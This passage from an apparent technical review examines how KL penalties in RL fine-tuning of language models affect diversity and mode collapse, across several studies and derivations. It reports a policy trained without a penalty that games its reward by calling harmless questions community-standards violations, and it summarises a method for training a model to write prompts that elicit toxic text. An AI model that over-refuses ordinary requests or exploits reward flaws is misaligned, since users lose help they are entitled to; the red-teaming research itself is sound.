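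The ordering also depends on the implementation. Yao and colleagues repeated the comparison after subtracting a baseline, the average KL per token multiplied by the number of tokens left, so the penalty would no longer push every token in the same direction. Reverse KL dropped from 84.8% to 68.3% on MATH500, below forward KL at 75.2%, but moved ahead of forward KL on AIME 2025. Subtracting the baseline changed reverse KL's MATH500 score by more than the choice of direction had.

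### Fewer answers to questions the model has not solved

The lost coverage described so far could come from problems on which the policy was rewarded for something else. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found signs of a loss on questions where the policy had received no reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base with GRPO on either 7,500 easier or 3,840 harder mathematics questions. They then treated each training run as a series of attempts at the training questions and compared it with the same number of attempts by the unchanged starting model.

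The model in training solved new questions faster at first, but later slowed down. By the end, it had solved fewer of the training questions than the starting model had with the same number of samples.

The model trained with GRPO produced fewer distinct answers than the starting model, even on questions that it had not yet solved. This could not happen if training on one question had no effect on others. When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO's reward term is zero, and the KL term can only pull the model back towards its starting point. The model should therefore keep producing the starting model's full range of answers until it finds a correct one. Song and colleagues conclude that the concentration of answers on solved questions spreads to unsolved ones, which they call the transfer of diversity degradation.

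The comparison is imperfect because the two models leave different questions unsolved, and some questions produce more wrong answers than others. The smaller number of solved questions supports the same conclusion and does not depend on this choice of questions.

Final answers are a convenient unit for measuring coverage because there are few enough to count. Even with many samples, the starting models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average. However, the count treats two different methods that reach the same answer as one. On an unsolved question, all the answers counted are wrong, and more distinct answers improve the chance of finding the right one but do not guarantee it.

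Song and colleagues used these counts to change the reward. One of their methods adds a bonus that shrinks with the square root of the number of times an answer has appeared in training. On its own, this bonus helped the model solve more training questions but did not consistently improve test results. When they subtracted a constant from the bonus, so that common answers were penalised, test pass@k improved in most settings. A second method, Batch, penalises an answer for each repetition within the current group.

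In groups of eight answers, the model trained with plain GRPO gave 2.28 distinct answers to solved questions and 4.81 to unsolved ones. With Batch, it still gave 2.28 to solved questions but gave 5.39 to unsolved ones. With the historical bonus and its constant, the numbers were 2.27 and 4.86, within the noise of the GRPO result. Batch also had better pass@k at large k towards the end of training. Batch acts directly on the variety of answers, without changing the divergence.

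### Which model supplies the samples

These GRPO runs used the k3 estimator as the KL term in the loss. Song and colleagues note that, given Tang and Munos's result, this in effect minimises the forward KL, but the range of answers still shrank.

One explanation is where the samples come from. GRPO estimates the penalty on the policy's own responses. Once a method has become very rare, these usually contain no example of it, so the penalty does not directly raise its probability. DPH-RL uses responses from the reference model. If that model uses the method 1% of the time, a thousand of its responses contain about ten examples, and each directly raises the method's probability. FRPO's published algorithm draws all responses from the policy, so a forward-KL term computed on them would usually miss very rare methods too.

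This also affects how to interpret Li and colleagues' baseline. If their reverse-KL runs used GRPO's usual k3 estimator in the loss, both sides of the comparison had a forward-KL gradient and differed mainly in where their samples came from.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) approximates a different forward KL, measured from a target that favours high-reward responses instead of from the reference model. For each group of sampled responses, it sets target probabilities in proportion to exp(r/α), where r is the reward and α is a temperature, and trains the policy's relative probabilities towards them with a squared-difference loss. On hard optimisation problems such as route planning, solution quality relative to near-optimal solutions rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9%. The target can stop the policy from favouring one good response over another in the same group, but it covers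 only the responses the policy has just sampled. For example, a method that the policy uses with a probability of 1% is missing from 92% of groups of eight.

A forward-KL penalty does not guarantee coverage, even with the right samples. Suppose the 1% method is correct, but a reward model scores it one point below the common method. At β = 0.1, the best policy under a reverse-KL penalty uses the rarer method in 0.00005% of responses, and its pass@100 on the problem that needs this method is 0.005%. Under a forward-KL penalty, the share is 0.09% and pass@100 is 8.7%, which is far better but still well below the reference model's 63%. The share is also roughly proportional to β, so a policy with a weak forward-KL penalty can collapse too.

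The forward KL preserves the reference model's mistakes as much as its rare good methods, so DPH-RL rehearses only correct answers. No penalty towards the reference model can add a method that the reference model lacks.

Responses from the reference model are the better sample for checking coverage, whatever the training method. A developer can collect the reference model's correct answers to a set of problems and compute their log-probabilities under both the reference model and the policy. Where answers are much less likely under the policy, the developer can draw more samples from it on those problems to see whether it has lost the method or only changed the wording.

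## What the KL-regularised objective asks the model to become

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective is often already mode-collapsed, meaning that it concentrates on one or a few kinds of good response when there are many. By this argument, a better optimiser or more compute would in those cases bring a model closer to collapse rather than restore the lost coverage.

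### Training towards a target

The earlier derivation of the best policy π\* shows that raising the objective amounts to lowering the KL from the policy to π\*. So π\* is a target distribution, and a policy that reaches it has the same diversity as π\*.

The more familiar explanation for collapse is that the reverse KL is "mode-seeking", while the forward KL is "mass-covering". Textbooks use these terms because fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks puts the curve on one peak under the reverse KL and spreads it over both under the forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues show in a simulation that this difference disappears when every outcome has its own adjustable probability, since the fitted distribution can then match both peaks under either divergence. They treat language models as similarly flexible and look for the cause of collapse in the target.

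### Reward gaps and reference probabilities

In the ratio of two target probabilities, the normalising constant Z cancels:

log [π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

If the reference model assigns two responses equal probability, the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy grows exponentially with the difference in reward. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better response e¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus with the same coefficient would give the same factor.

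If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the responses keep the odds they had under the reference model, whatever the value of β. In one simulation, the ratio between two equally good answers stayed at 15 to 1 after training. This case matters for RLVR, where every correct answer usually earns a reward of 1. GX-Chen and colleagues count a very uneven result as collapsed, because they call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward responses have a high probability. But the reference model was just as uneven, so this target retains all of the reference model's diversity among correct answers.

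If two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more likely. In another simulation, a response with a reward of 0.75 had a reference probability of 1.7%, and a response with a reward of 1 had 0.26%. The formula gives them equal probability at β = 0.132, and the more likely response under the trained policy changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. At β = 0.01, the higher-reward response is about ten billion times as likely as the other.

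### The target under a forward-KL penalty

With a forward-KL penalty, the optimum is instead β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), which Tang and Munos also derived. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that training with this penalty does not, in general, minimise the forward KL from any fixed distribution, so the "mass-covering" label doesn't apply. When two correct methods earn equal rewards, this optimum also keeps their odds under the reference model, so the rarer method stays just as rare relative to the common one.

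They conclude that coverage depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, and less on the direction of the KL. But the direction matters a great deal when rewards are unequal. In the example with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the forward-KL optimum makes the better response about 200 times as likely as the worse one, compared with 10⁴³ times under reverse KL.

### Changing the target with MARA

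GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the rewards so that the target itself is diverse. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold τ for a good response and picks as an anchor z the good response that the reference model finds most likely. Rewards below the threshold stay the same, and every good response y gets

r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Under a reverse-KL penalty, the bonus exactly offsets the reference model's preference, so all good responses have the same probability in the target. Suppose two methods both have a reward of 1, and the reference model uses them 95% and 5% of the time. At β = 0.1, the rarer method gets a bonus of 0.1 · log 19 ≈ 0.29, and the target gives each method a probability of 50%.

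In this example, the ordinary target is the reference model itself, so its KL is zero, and its entropy is 0.20 nats. The MARA target has a KL of 0.83 and an entropy of 0.69 nats. Treating lower KL as a sign of greater diversity would therefore lead to choosing the less diverse policy.

The bonus also removes the reference model's influence on everything above the threshold. If a checker accepts a garbled solution because its final number is right, the MARA target gives that text the same probability as a clear solution. Because the target spreads probability evenly over these texts, a method with more acceptable wordings still gets a larger share of the probability.

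### What the tests of MARA showed

In the simplest test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally if the format was right. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run collapsed onto a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still produced both answers almost equally often.

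This is good evidence for the method but weaker evidence for the explanation. Because the rewards are equal, the ordinary target keeps the starting model's odds between 1 and 2. Unless that model hardly ever answered 2, the runs collapsed further than their target. Any run that ended on 2 moved in the opposite direction from what the target allows. The conference version of the paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), attributes collapse to the objective "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used", but here the training process must have contributed.

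The second test trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat requests, using one reward model for training and another for scoring. MARA was added to the RLOO algorithm, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

| Model | Reward (separate model) | EAD | Embedding diversity | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
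| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct responses. The gain in distinct responses over RLOO is therefore within the noise with reverse KL. With forward KL, it is about twice the standard error of the difference. Diversity of meaning, measured by embeddings, fell in every trained model, and MARA did not restore it.

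They also applied MARA to a language model that designs drug molecules. With MARA, the model generated slightly more distinct high-scoring molecules, but there was no clear evidence that it generated more kinds. On one task, the number of distinct high-scoring molecules rose from 6,569 to 6,834, while a coarser count of structurally different ones fell from 67 to 59. On another, the two counts rose from 5,433 to 5,635 and from 35 to 36.

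### How a majority becomes near-certainty

Slocum and colleagues reached a similar formula from a different concern, the treatment of minority opinions, and they blame the KL penalty. Suppose a share p of raters prefers response y to response y′. Under the Bradley–Terry model, p = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), so the reward gap is log [p/(1 − p)]. Putting this gap into the exponential tilt gives

π\*(y) / π\*(y′) = [π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)] · [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

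The probability of y is proportional to π_ref(y) · p^(1/β), and that of y′ to π_ref(y′) · (1 − p)^(1/β). Slocum and colleagues report that β usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares, p and 1 − p, to a power between 10 and 100.

The table shows the result for p = 0.8 when the reference model gives both answers a probability of 50%.

| β | Odds of the majority answer | Minority answer | KL |
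|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 20% | 0.193 |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 5.9% | 0.469 |
| 0.2 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.098% | 0.685 |
| 0.1 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 0.0001% | 0.693 |

At β = 0.1, an answer that 80% of raters prefer gets 99.9999% of the probability, at a KL of only 0.69 nats. Complete collapse would give a KL of log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 makes the minority answer a thousand times rarer but raises the KL by less than 0.01 nats.

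Slocum and colleagues also imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four policies get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the votes. If the rewards reflect these shares and the reference model gives each policy equal probability, the optimal model at β = 0.1 gives the leading policy a probability of 99.996%.

They extend the argument to wording and expect the optimal policy to choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even if raters hardly care which it uses. Whether it does depends on how weak the raters' preference is. If raters split 50–50, the reward gap is zero and the policy keeps the reference model's odds. If they split 55–45, the preferred synonym gets 88% of the probability at β = 0.1, and its odds are about 500 million to 1 at β = 0.01.

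### Soft Preference Learning

Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the method of Slocum and colleagues, gives the entropy and cross-entropy parts of the KL penalty separate coefficients:

expected reward + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

The optimum for two answers is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α). With an even reference model and p = 0.8, α = 0.2 gives the minority answer one response in about a thousand, and α = 1 gives it 20%, the same as its share of raters. SPL can also train directly on preference pairs, with this loss in place of DPO's:

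−log σ( α log [π(y⁺) / π(y⁻)] − β log [π_ref(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁻)] )

When α = β, this is ordinary DPO. For a larger α, the optimum is the DPO policy's distribution over whole responses, raised to the power β/α and renormalised. Slocum and colleagues call α/β a global temperature, in contrast to the usual per-token temperature.

Their first experiment compared the two kinds of temperature on Mistral-7B-Instruct, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with β = 0.1. They drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of quality against three measures of diversity. On all nine plots, SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with a higher token temperature. On six of them, it also beat every common method for cutting off improbable tokens. Token temperatures not far above 1 often produced unintelligible text. SPL's text remained mostly readable at global temperatures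 up to 11, though its quality also declined.

The second experiment used 128 attempts per mathematics problem. On hard problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, SPL solved 10% more than DPO and 4% more than DPO with a higher token temperature. SPL matched DPO's 128-attempt result in 84 attempts. Plain DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

SPL with a higher global temperature also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. DPO reached about the same accuracy but made calibration worse than in the starting model.

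### The KL term, a small β or the reward

SPL's success does not show that the KL penalty causes collapse. Its objective is the same as

expected reward − β · KL(π || π_ref) + (α − β) · H(π)

SPL keeps the full KL penalty and adds an entropy bonus. If the reference model assigns every response equal probability, increasing the coefficient of an ordinary KL penalty to α gives the same policy.

We can find the cause of the concentration by changing one component at a time. When the two answers have an 80–20 preference and the reference model is even, the best policy without a penalty or bonus always gives the majority answer. A KL penalty or an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.1 leaves the minority answer a one-in-a-million chance, and a coefficient of 1 leaves it 20%. In this case, the reward causes the concentration, and the small coefficient is too weak to prevent it.

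The reference model might also use two equally rewarded methods 95% and 5% of the time. Without a penalty, every mixture of the two is equally good. An entropy bonus leads to 50% each, while the KL penalty leads to 95% and 5% at any β. The cross-entropy part of the KL penalty keeps the policy uneven here. The penalty prevents the policy from becoming more diverse than the reference model, but it does not remove any of the reference model's diversity.

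*SAGE*, a method for RLVR, targets this second effect. Its premise is that keeping a model close to its initial behaviour can concentrate learning on reasoning strategies that already dominate. SAGE keeps the KL penalty, because removing it could let the policy exploit flaws in the reward, but changes the reference model.

### Full support with almost no probability

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which concerns models that score single steps of reasoning, contains a proof that seems to rule out collapse. If the reference model gives every response a positive probability, so does π\*, because the exponential factor is never zero. The paper concludes that the trained generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

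The first half of this is correct, but a positive probability can be too small to matter. The minority answer above is still in the model's support at a probability of one in a million. Language models have full support whatever the objective, so full support doesn't distinguish a diverse model from a collapsed one.

A more useful guarantee says how much probability remains. Z is an average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, so it is at most exp(r_max/β), where r_max is the highest reward. Therefore

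π\*(y) ≥ π_ref(y) · exp(−[r_max − r(y)] / β)

With rewards between 0 and 1, every response keeps at least 37% of its reference probability at β = 1. This minimum falls to 0.0045% at β = 0.1 and to e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ at β = 0.001.

For responses with the highest reward, the exponent is zero, so they never become rarer than they were under the reference model. In RLVR, every correct answer has the highest reward, so at the optimum pass@k cannot fall on any training question. Yet the models that Song and colleagues trained solved fewer of their training questions than the starting model did. The optimum of a KL-penalised objective explains neither that loss nor why Qwen2.5-3B stopped answering 2.

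### How equally good answers disappear in training

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows how weakly the objective preserves variety when a response is either right or wrong. Without a KL penalty, all policies that are always right earn the same reward of 1, including one that repeats a single correct answer. With a penalty, as β goes to zero, the target approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the proportions among the right ones unchanged.

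In Dymetman's example, the reference model gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong ones 0.25 each. The filtered model has a KL of log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while a policy that always gives the first answer has a KL of log 10 ≈ 2.30. The filtered model's KL penalty is therefore smaller, but only by 1.61β. This difference equals 0.16 in reward at β = 0.1 but only 0.0016 at β = 0.001, which is about the reward lost by getting one answer in 600 wrong.

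When β is small, a policy that can't match the target exactly may gain more from a little extra accuracy than from variety. Dymetman gives an example with two imperfect policies. One is right 93% of the time and keeps the proportions of the filtered model. The other is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of its responses. In this example, the concentrated policy has the higher objective once β is below about 0.064, and the target is already right 99.995% of the time at β = 0.1. A smaller β could therefore hardly improve the target's accuracy but would further weaken the protection of variety. Dymetman argues that real models usually can't match the target exactly either, and that lowering β drives them towards a few correct answers.

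The training process can also favour common answers by itself. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a policy that has one adjustable score (a logit) per answer and climbs the gradient of expected reward without sampling noise. The logit of answer i then changes at the rate

p_i · (r_i − average reward)

where p_i is the current probability of the answer. Of two equally good answers, the more common one gains faster. Suppose two correct answers start at 40% and 10%, and wrong answers make up the remaining 50%. By the time the wrong answers have fallen to 1%, the ratio between the correct ones has grown from 4 to 1 to about 30 to 1, although expected reward is indifferent between them. The drift slows as the wrong answers disappear, because the average reward approaches that of the correct answers.

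Sinha and colleagues say that this equation holds regardless of KL regularisation, but their theorem covers expected reward alone. A KL penalty adds a term to the gradient that pulls the odds back towards the reference model's, and the reward and KL terms balance at π\*. Elsewhere they say, more cautiously, that the penalty opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning. The penalty's gradient is proportional to β, so a small β does little to counteract the drift or the random fluctuations of training.

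Their remedy divides each reward by the estimated probability of the answer, so common answers no longer gain probability faster than rare ones. They tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with many valid solutions, and measured the share of valid solutions each trained model found. Compared with plain GRPO, the remedy raised the share from 16.0% to 43.9% for causal graphs, from 31.6% to 90.0% for three-dimensional structures, and from 9.5% to 60.7% for logical programs. All models were trained with a KL penalty towards the pretrained model, so the penalty did not prevent the narrow results of plain GRPO. The method estimates each probability from how often an answer occurs in a group of samples, and with groups of four, the share for causal graphs reached only 17.6%.

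Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises the reverse KL to its target, which makes the model concentrate on some likely regions of the target and neglect others. The bell-curve example shows that this happens when the model cannot represent the target. Their argument explains the test with 1 and 2 less convincingly, because the MARA runs show that the same model can give both answers. Weak regularisation combined with the drift towards common answers is a more plausible cause there.

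### Whether concentration is a fault

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the target π\* as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. They argue that maximising reward alone is the wrong objective for a language model because it leads to a degenerate distribution, and that the KL penalty turns training into an approximation of the posterior.

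On this reading, 1/β acts as the number of independent observations. In the two-answer example, β = 1 corresponds to one observation that favours the majority answer by 4 to 1, and β = 0.1 corresponds to ten such observations, which together favour it by 4¹⁰ to 1. Whether so much confidence is justified depends on what the raters' disagreement means.

Suppose a question has one right answer and each rater independently finds it 80% of the time. If eight out of ten raters choose an answer, the odds that it is right are 4⁸/4² = 4,096 to 1. A model that always gives this answer will almost certainly be right, while one that reproduces the raters' shares will be wrong a fifth of the time. Users should want concentration on such questions. Slocum and colleagues accept part of this objection. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the training data, probably in large part through random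 error, and the paper notes that when disagreement is error, giving extra weight to the majority removes noise, as a vote does.

If the raters disagree because their values differ, outvoting the minority doesn't make it wrong, and giving the majority answer a probability of 99.9999% misrepresents the raters. Concentrating probability on one answer also does harm when a user can try several. Slocum and colleagues describe a geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates lead to the solution. If the reference model gives the two approaches equal probability and β = 0.1, the optimal policy uses coordinates in 1.7% of its attempts. It has a 24% chance of trying them at least once in 16 attempts, compared with more than 99.9% for a policy that keeps the 60–40 split. Expected reward doesn't capture this difference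 because it scores each response separately, so a second copy of a good answer adds as much as a new one.

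## Whether a stronger KL penalty preserves diversity

If the KL penalty preserves diversity, policies trained with a larger β should give more varied responses. Kirk and colleagues tested this with PPO on summaries of Reddit posts and found that a larger β made responses less varied. Three other studies found that a stronger penalty does help preserve diversity, but with some loss of reward or accuracy.

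### Less diversity at a larger β

Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model from 2023, on about 120,000 posts with summaries. They fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons and trained the policy with PPO at β = 0.05. They then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Per-input diversity was far lower after PPO than after SFT, both in wording (EAD) and in meaning (embedding distance), but NLI diversity hardly changed.

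A similar experiment with OPT, an older family of open models with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, gave a clearer result, with all three measures falling at every size. For the largest model, EAD fell from 0.79 to 0.07 and embedding distance from 0.45 to 0.06. Sixteen copies of one summary would have an EAD of about 1/16, or 0.06, so this policy gave nearly the same summary of a post every time. Its summaries of different posts were still as varied as the SFT model's, with an EAD of 0.87 and an embedding distance of 0.73 for both, so a user who asked for one summary per post would not have noticed the collapse.

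The loss of diversity may depend on the task or on how diversity is measured. In initial tests on instruction following, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between PPO and SFT models. They suspect that the diversity measures work less well on long responses.

The sweep covered summarisation policies trained at β = 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Larger coefficients led to lower diversity. Quality also generally fell, as judged by GPT-4 against reference summaries.

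This is puzzling because the best policy approaches the SFT model as β grows. If the rewards of the SFT model's summaries are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, then by the earlier formula KL = σ²/(2β²), the best policy for β = 1.0 is only 0.5 nats from the SFT model. Collapsing onto a single summary would require a much larger KL. If the most likely summary of a post has a probability of e⁻²⁰ under the SFT model, a policy that always gives it has a KL of 20 nats for that post. The KL penalty is then 20 units of reward at β = 1.0 but only 0.2 at β = 0.01.

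The KL each policy actually reached would help to explain the result, but Kirk and colleagues plot it only for their main run, at β = 0.05. The policy at β = 1.0 may have stayed close to the SFT model and still lost diversity, or it may have moved far away despite the penalty. Its lower quality fits both possibilities, because a policy wins fewer comparisons if it has barely moved or if a bad run has damaged it. The error bars measure the spread across posts, not how much the result would vary between training runs.

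### Possible explanations

The objective could be part of the explanation, because the entropy of the best policy need not rise steadily with β. Suppose the reference model gives a decent response with reward 1 half the time. A hundred excellent responses with reward 2 share 0.1% of the probability, and a hundred poor ones with reward 0 share the remaining 49.9%. The reference model's entropy is 3.0 nats. At β = 0.3, the best policy gives the decent response 92% of the time and has an entropy of only 0.73 nats. At β = 0.1, it gives an excellent response 98% of the time and has an entropy of 4.6 nats. Here the stronger penalty leaves less diversity even with perfect optimisation. But the effect has to vanish as β grows further, and there is little room for it at 0.5 nats from the SFT model, so problems in training seem a more likely explanation.

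One possible explanation is noise, because single estimates of PPO's KL penalty vary widely. The gradient errors that Tang and Munos found do not apply here, since the penalty is part of the reward. In Schulman's test with two normal distributions, the log-ratio had a standard deviation of 1 at a KL of 0.5 nats. At β = 1.0, that would add as much variation to the reward as the quality of the summaries does in the example above, whereas at β = 0.01 it would add a hundredth as much. Kirk and colleagues also normalised the advantages, which are the differences between actual and predicted reward, to a fixed spread, so the updates stay large even when they are mostly noise.

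The value function is another possible cause. It starts from random weights and has to predict larger penalties when β is larger, and its errors also change the layers it shares with the policy.

The other training settings may not have suited a large β either. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) varied β in PPO runs on a LLaMA 7B model and kept all other settings from their best run, which used β = 0.2. The average reward was −2.86 at β = 0, −1.85 at β = 0.2 and −2.13 at β = 0.4. In theory, a policy without a penalty can earn the most reward. Mukobi and colleagues attribute the low scores at small β to unstable training, and 37% of the PPO runs in their search for good settings diverged. Kirk and colleagues chose a learning rate by validation reward and kept most other settings the same in every run, so those settings may also have been a poor fit for their runs at β = 0.5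 and 1.0.

These are hypotheses. If one of the training problems is the cause, the realised KL at β = 1.0 should be well above 0.5 nats.

### A supervised penalty that kept replies varied

Mukobi and colleagues propose SuperHF, which trains the policy without PPO. For each prompt, SuperHF samples 16 completions from the policy, selects the one a reward model scores highest, and trains the policy on it with an ordinary supervised loss plus a KL penalty. It then uses the updated policy for the next prompt.

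Without a penalty, the effects of repeated selection accumulate. If each round picked the best of 16 completions and the policy learned to reproduce the selected completions perfectly, five rounds would be equivalent to picking the best of 16⁵ ≈ 1 million completions from the starting model, with a KL of about 12.9 nats from that model. Real updates are much smaller, but they push the policy in the same direction for thousands of steps.

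Mukobi and colleagues measured collapse by computing METEOR, a word-overlap score normally used to evaluate machine translation, between pairs of completions to prompts from the same dataset. Without a KL penalty, the policy reached the highest reward, but its completions became very similar. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, it replied that the conversation violated community standards, and it gave close variants of this reply to nearly all provocative questions. With a KL coefficient of 0.35, the reward was slightly lower, and the similarity stayed almost the same as in the original LLaMA model.

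They also varied the coefficient from 0 to 0.5 with five random seeds. A wider range of coefficients gave both high reward and varied completions when training started from an instruction-tuned model than when it started from the base model.

The form of the penalty helps to explain why it worked. Mukobi and colleagues write it as a forward KL, so with q for the distribution of selected completions, the loss is

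KL(q || π) + β · KL(π_ref || π)

For a fixed q, this has its minimum at a mixture of the two distributions:

π(y) = [q(y) + β π_ref(y)] / (1 + β)

At β = 0.35, the reference model contributes 0.35/1.35 ≈ 26% of the mixture. If the mixture applied to whole responses, each would keep at least 26% of its reference probability after any number of rounds. But training works token by token, so the guaranteed minimum for a whole response shrinks by a factor of 0.26 with each token, to almost nothing over a completion of up to 64 tokens. The penalty therefore protects the choice at each token better than any particular response. Because it is part of a supervised loss, it also avoids much of the noise that affects a penalty in PPO's reward.

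The experiment uses METEOR to compare replies to different prompts, so it mainly measures across-input diversity. Kirk and colleagues found collapse mostly among responses to the same prompt.

### Drift between equally good answers

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies per-input diversity in a setting simple enough for proofs. A one-layer Transformer has to find a path between two nodes in a 100-node network. It first learns from random example paths and then trains with plain policy gradient, the method PPO builds on. A valid path earns a reward of 1 and any other path earns 0. The proofs assume that the model chooses the next node based only on the current node and the destination.

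The paper's theorem on diversity applies to a model that no longer makes mistakes. Without a KL penalty, each further update on average moves the model's distribution over valid next nodes away from uniform or, at best, leaves it unchanged.

A short argument shows why. Let the n valid nodes have scores (logits) f_k and probabilities p_k. When the model picks node a and earns its reward, an update with step size η raises the logit of a by η(1 − p_a) and lowers every other logit by η p_k. Averaged over the model's own choices, the change in each logit is exactly zero. The distance from a uniform choice is

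KL(uniform || π) = log Σ exp(f_k) − (1/n) Σ f_k − log n

This is a convex function of the logits, and random changes that average to zero cannot lower the expected value of a convex function. So the model drifts towards a single path even though all valid paths earn the same reward.

The experiments agreed with this. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs and then kept losing paths, until 100 attempts at each pair of nodes produced only one distinct path. Its accuracy on new pairs also declined. With a KL penalty, the model kept many different paths, but its training accuracy stayed lower. A stronger penalty preserved more paths and lowered training accuracy further.

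A second theorem describes where training with a penalty can come to rest. For a given current node and destination, each next node k has either a probability of zero or

π(k) ∝ π_ref(k) · exp(s(k)/β)

where s(k) is the probability that a path through k is valid. This is the exponential tilt again, applied to a single step, so nodes with equally good prospects keep their reference odds. The cost in accuracy follows from the same formula. If the reference model steps into a dead end half the time and the other steps always succeed, the policy still does so 27% of the time at β = 1 and 0.7% of the time at β = 0.2.

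Once the policy gives a node zero probability, neither the reward nor the penalty can make the policy choose it again. The theorem therefore allows for a collapsed policy as well as a diverse one, and it doesn't guarantee that training reaches the diverse one.

The drift may be weaker with GRPO than with plain policy gradient, which keeps reinforcing whatever it happens to sample. GRPO's reward term is zero when every answer in a group is right.

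Results on larger models are mixed. In Li and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, adding a reverse-KL penalty to GRPO raised pass@16 on the training benchmark but lowered pass@k in mathematics. In Sinha and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty did not prevent narrow results.

### An explicit reward for novelty

Red-teaming is the search for prompts that make a model misbehave. Variety matters because each new kind of prompt may expose a different fault. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters, with the pretrained GPT-2 as the reference model. Its task was to extend the openings of film reviews so that a second GPT-2 model would continue them with toxic text.

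When Hong and colleagues varied β, larger values gave more diverse prompts, but fewer of them led to toxic text. They point out that a strong penalty makes the policy imitate a reference model that may be poor at red-teaming. The exponential tilt illustrates how much this can lower the success rate. If 1% of the reference model's prompts work and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, the best policy succeeds 2.7% of the time at β = 1 and 60% at β = 0.2. If the reference model succeeds half the time, the same values of β give 73% and 99.3%.

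Their own method adds an entropy bonus and a novelty reward, which is higher for prompts less similar to those the policy has already generated during training. In the film-review task, this method found about as many successful prompts as ordinary PPO, and they were much more diverse. No value of β matched it in both number and diversity. The entropy bonus alone slightly improved diversity in meaning but not in wording.

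The KL penalty and the entropy bonus depend only on the current policy, so neither penalizes a repeated prompt more than a new one, whereas the novelty reward falls with each repetition. The comparison somewhat favours the novelty reward, because that reward uses the same kinds of similarity (shared word sequences and sentence embeddings) as the final diversity scores.

### Coefficient, reference model and training length

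| Study | Model and task | Coefficients | Diversity measured | Effect of a stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, summaries | 0.01 to 1.0 | Between summaries of one post and across posts | Less diversity, generally lower quality |
| Mukobi and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, questions and instructions | 0 to 0.5 | Word overlap between replies within a dataset | Replies stay varied, slightly lower reward |
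| Wang and colleagues | One-layer Transformer, paths in a network | Zero and several positive values | Distinct correct paths in 100 samples | More diversity, lower training accuracy |
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-2 137M, red-teaming prompts | Above and below the usual value | Wording and meaning of successful prompts | More diversity, fewer successful prompts |

The KL coefficients in these studies are not on a common scale. Doubling all rewards has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, and the rewards range from a learned score for summaries to a simple check of a path. In SuperHF, β weighs the penalty against a supervised loss instead of a reward. The studies compare runs by coefficient, but testing whether staying close to the reference model preserves diversity would require comparing them by realised KL. Kirk and colleagues' result is good evidence that raising β in PPO is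 not a reliable way to gain diversity, but much weaker evidence about how much diversity a policy with a given KL retains.

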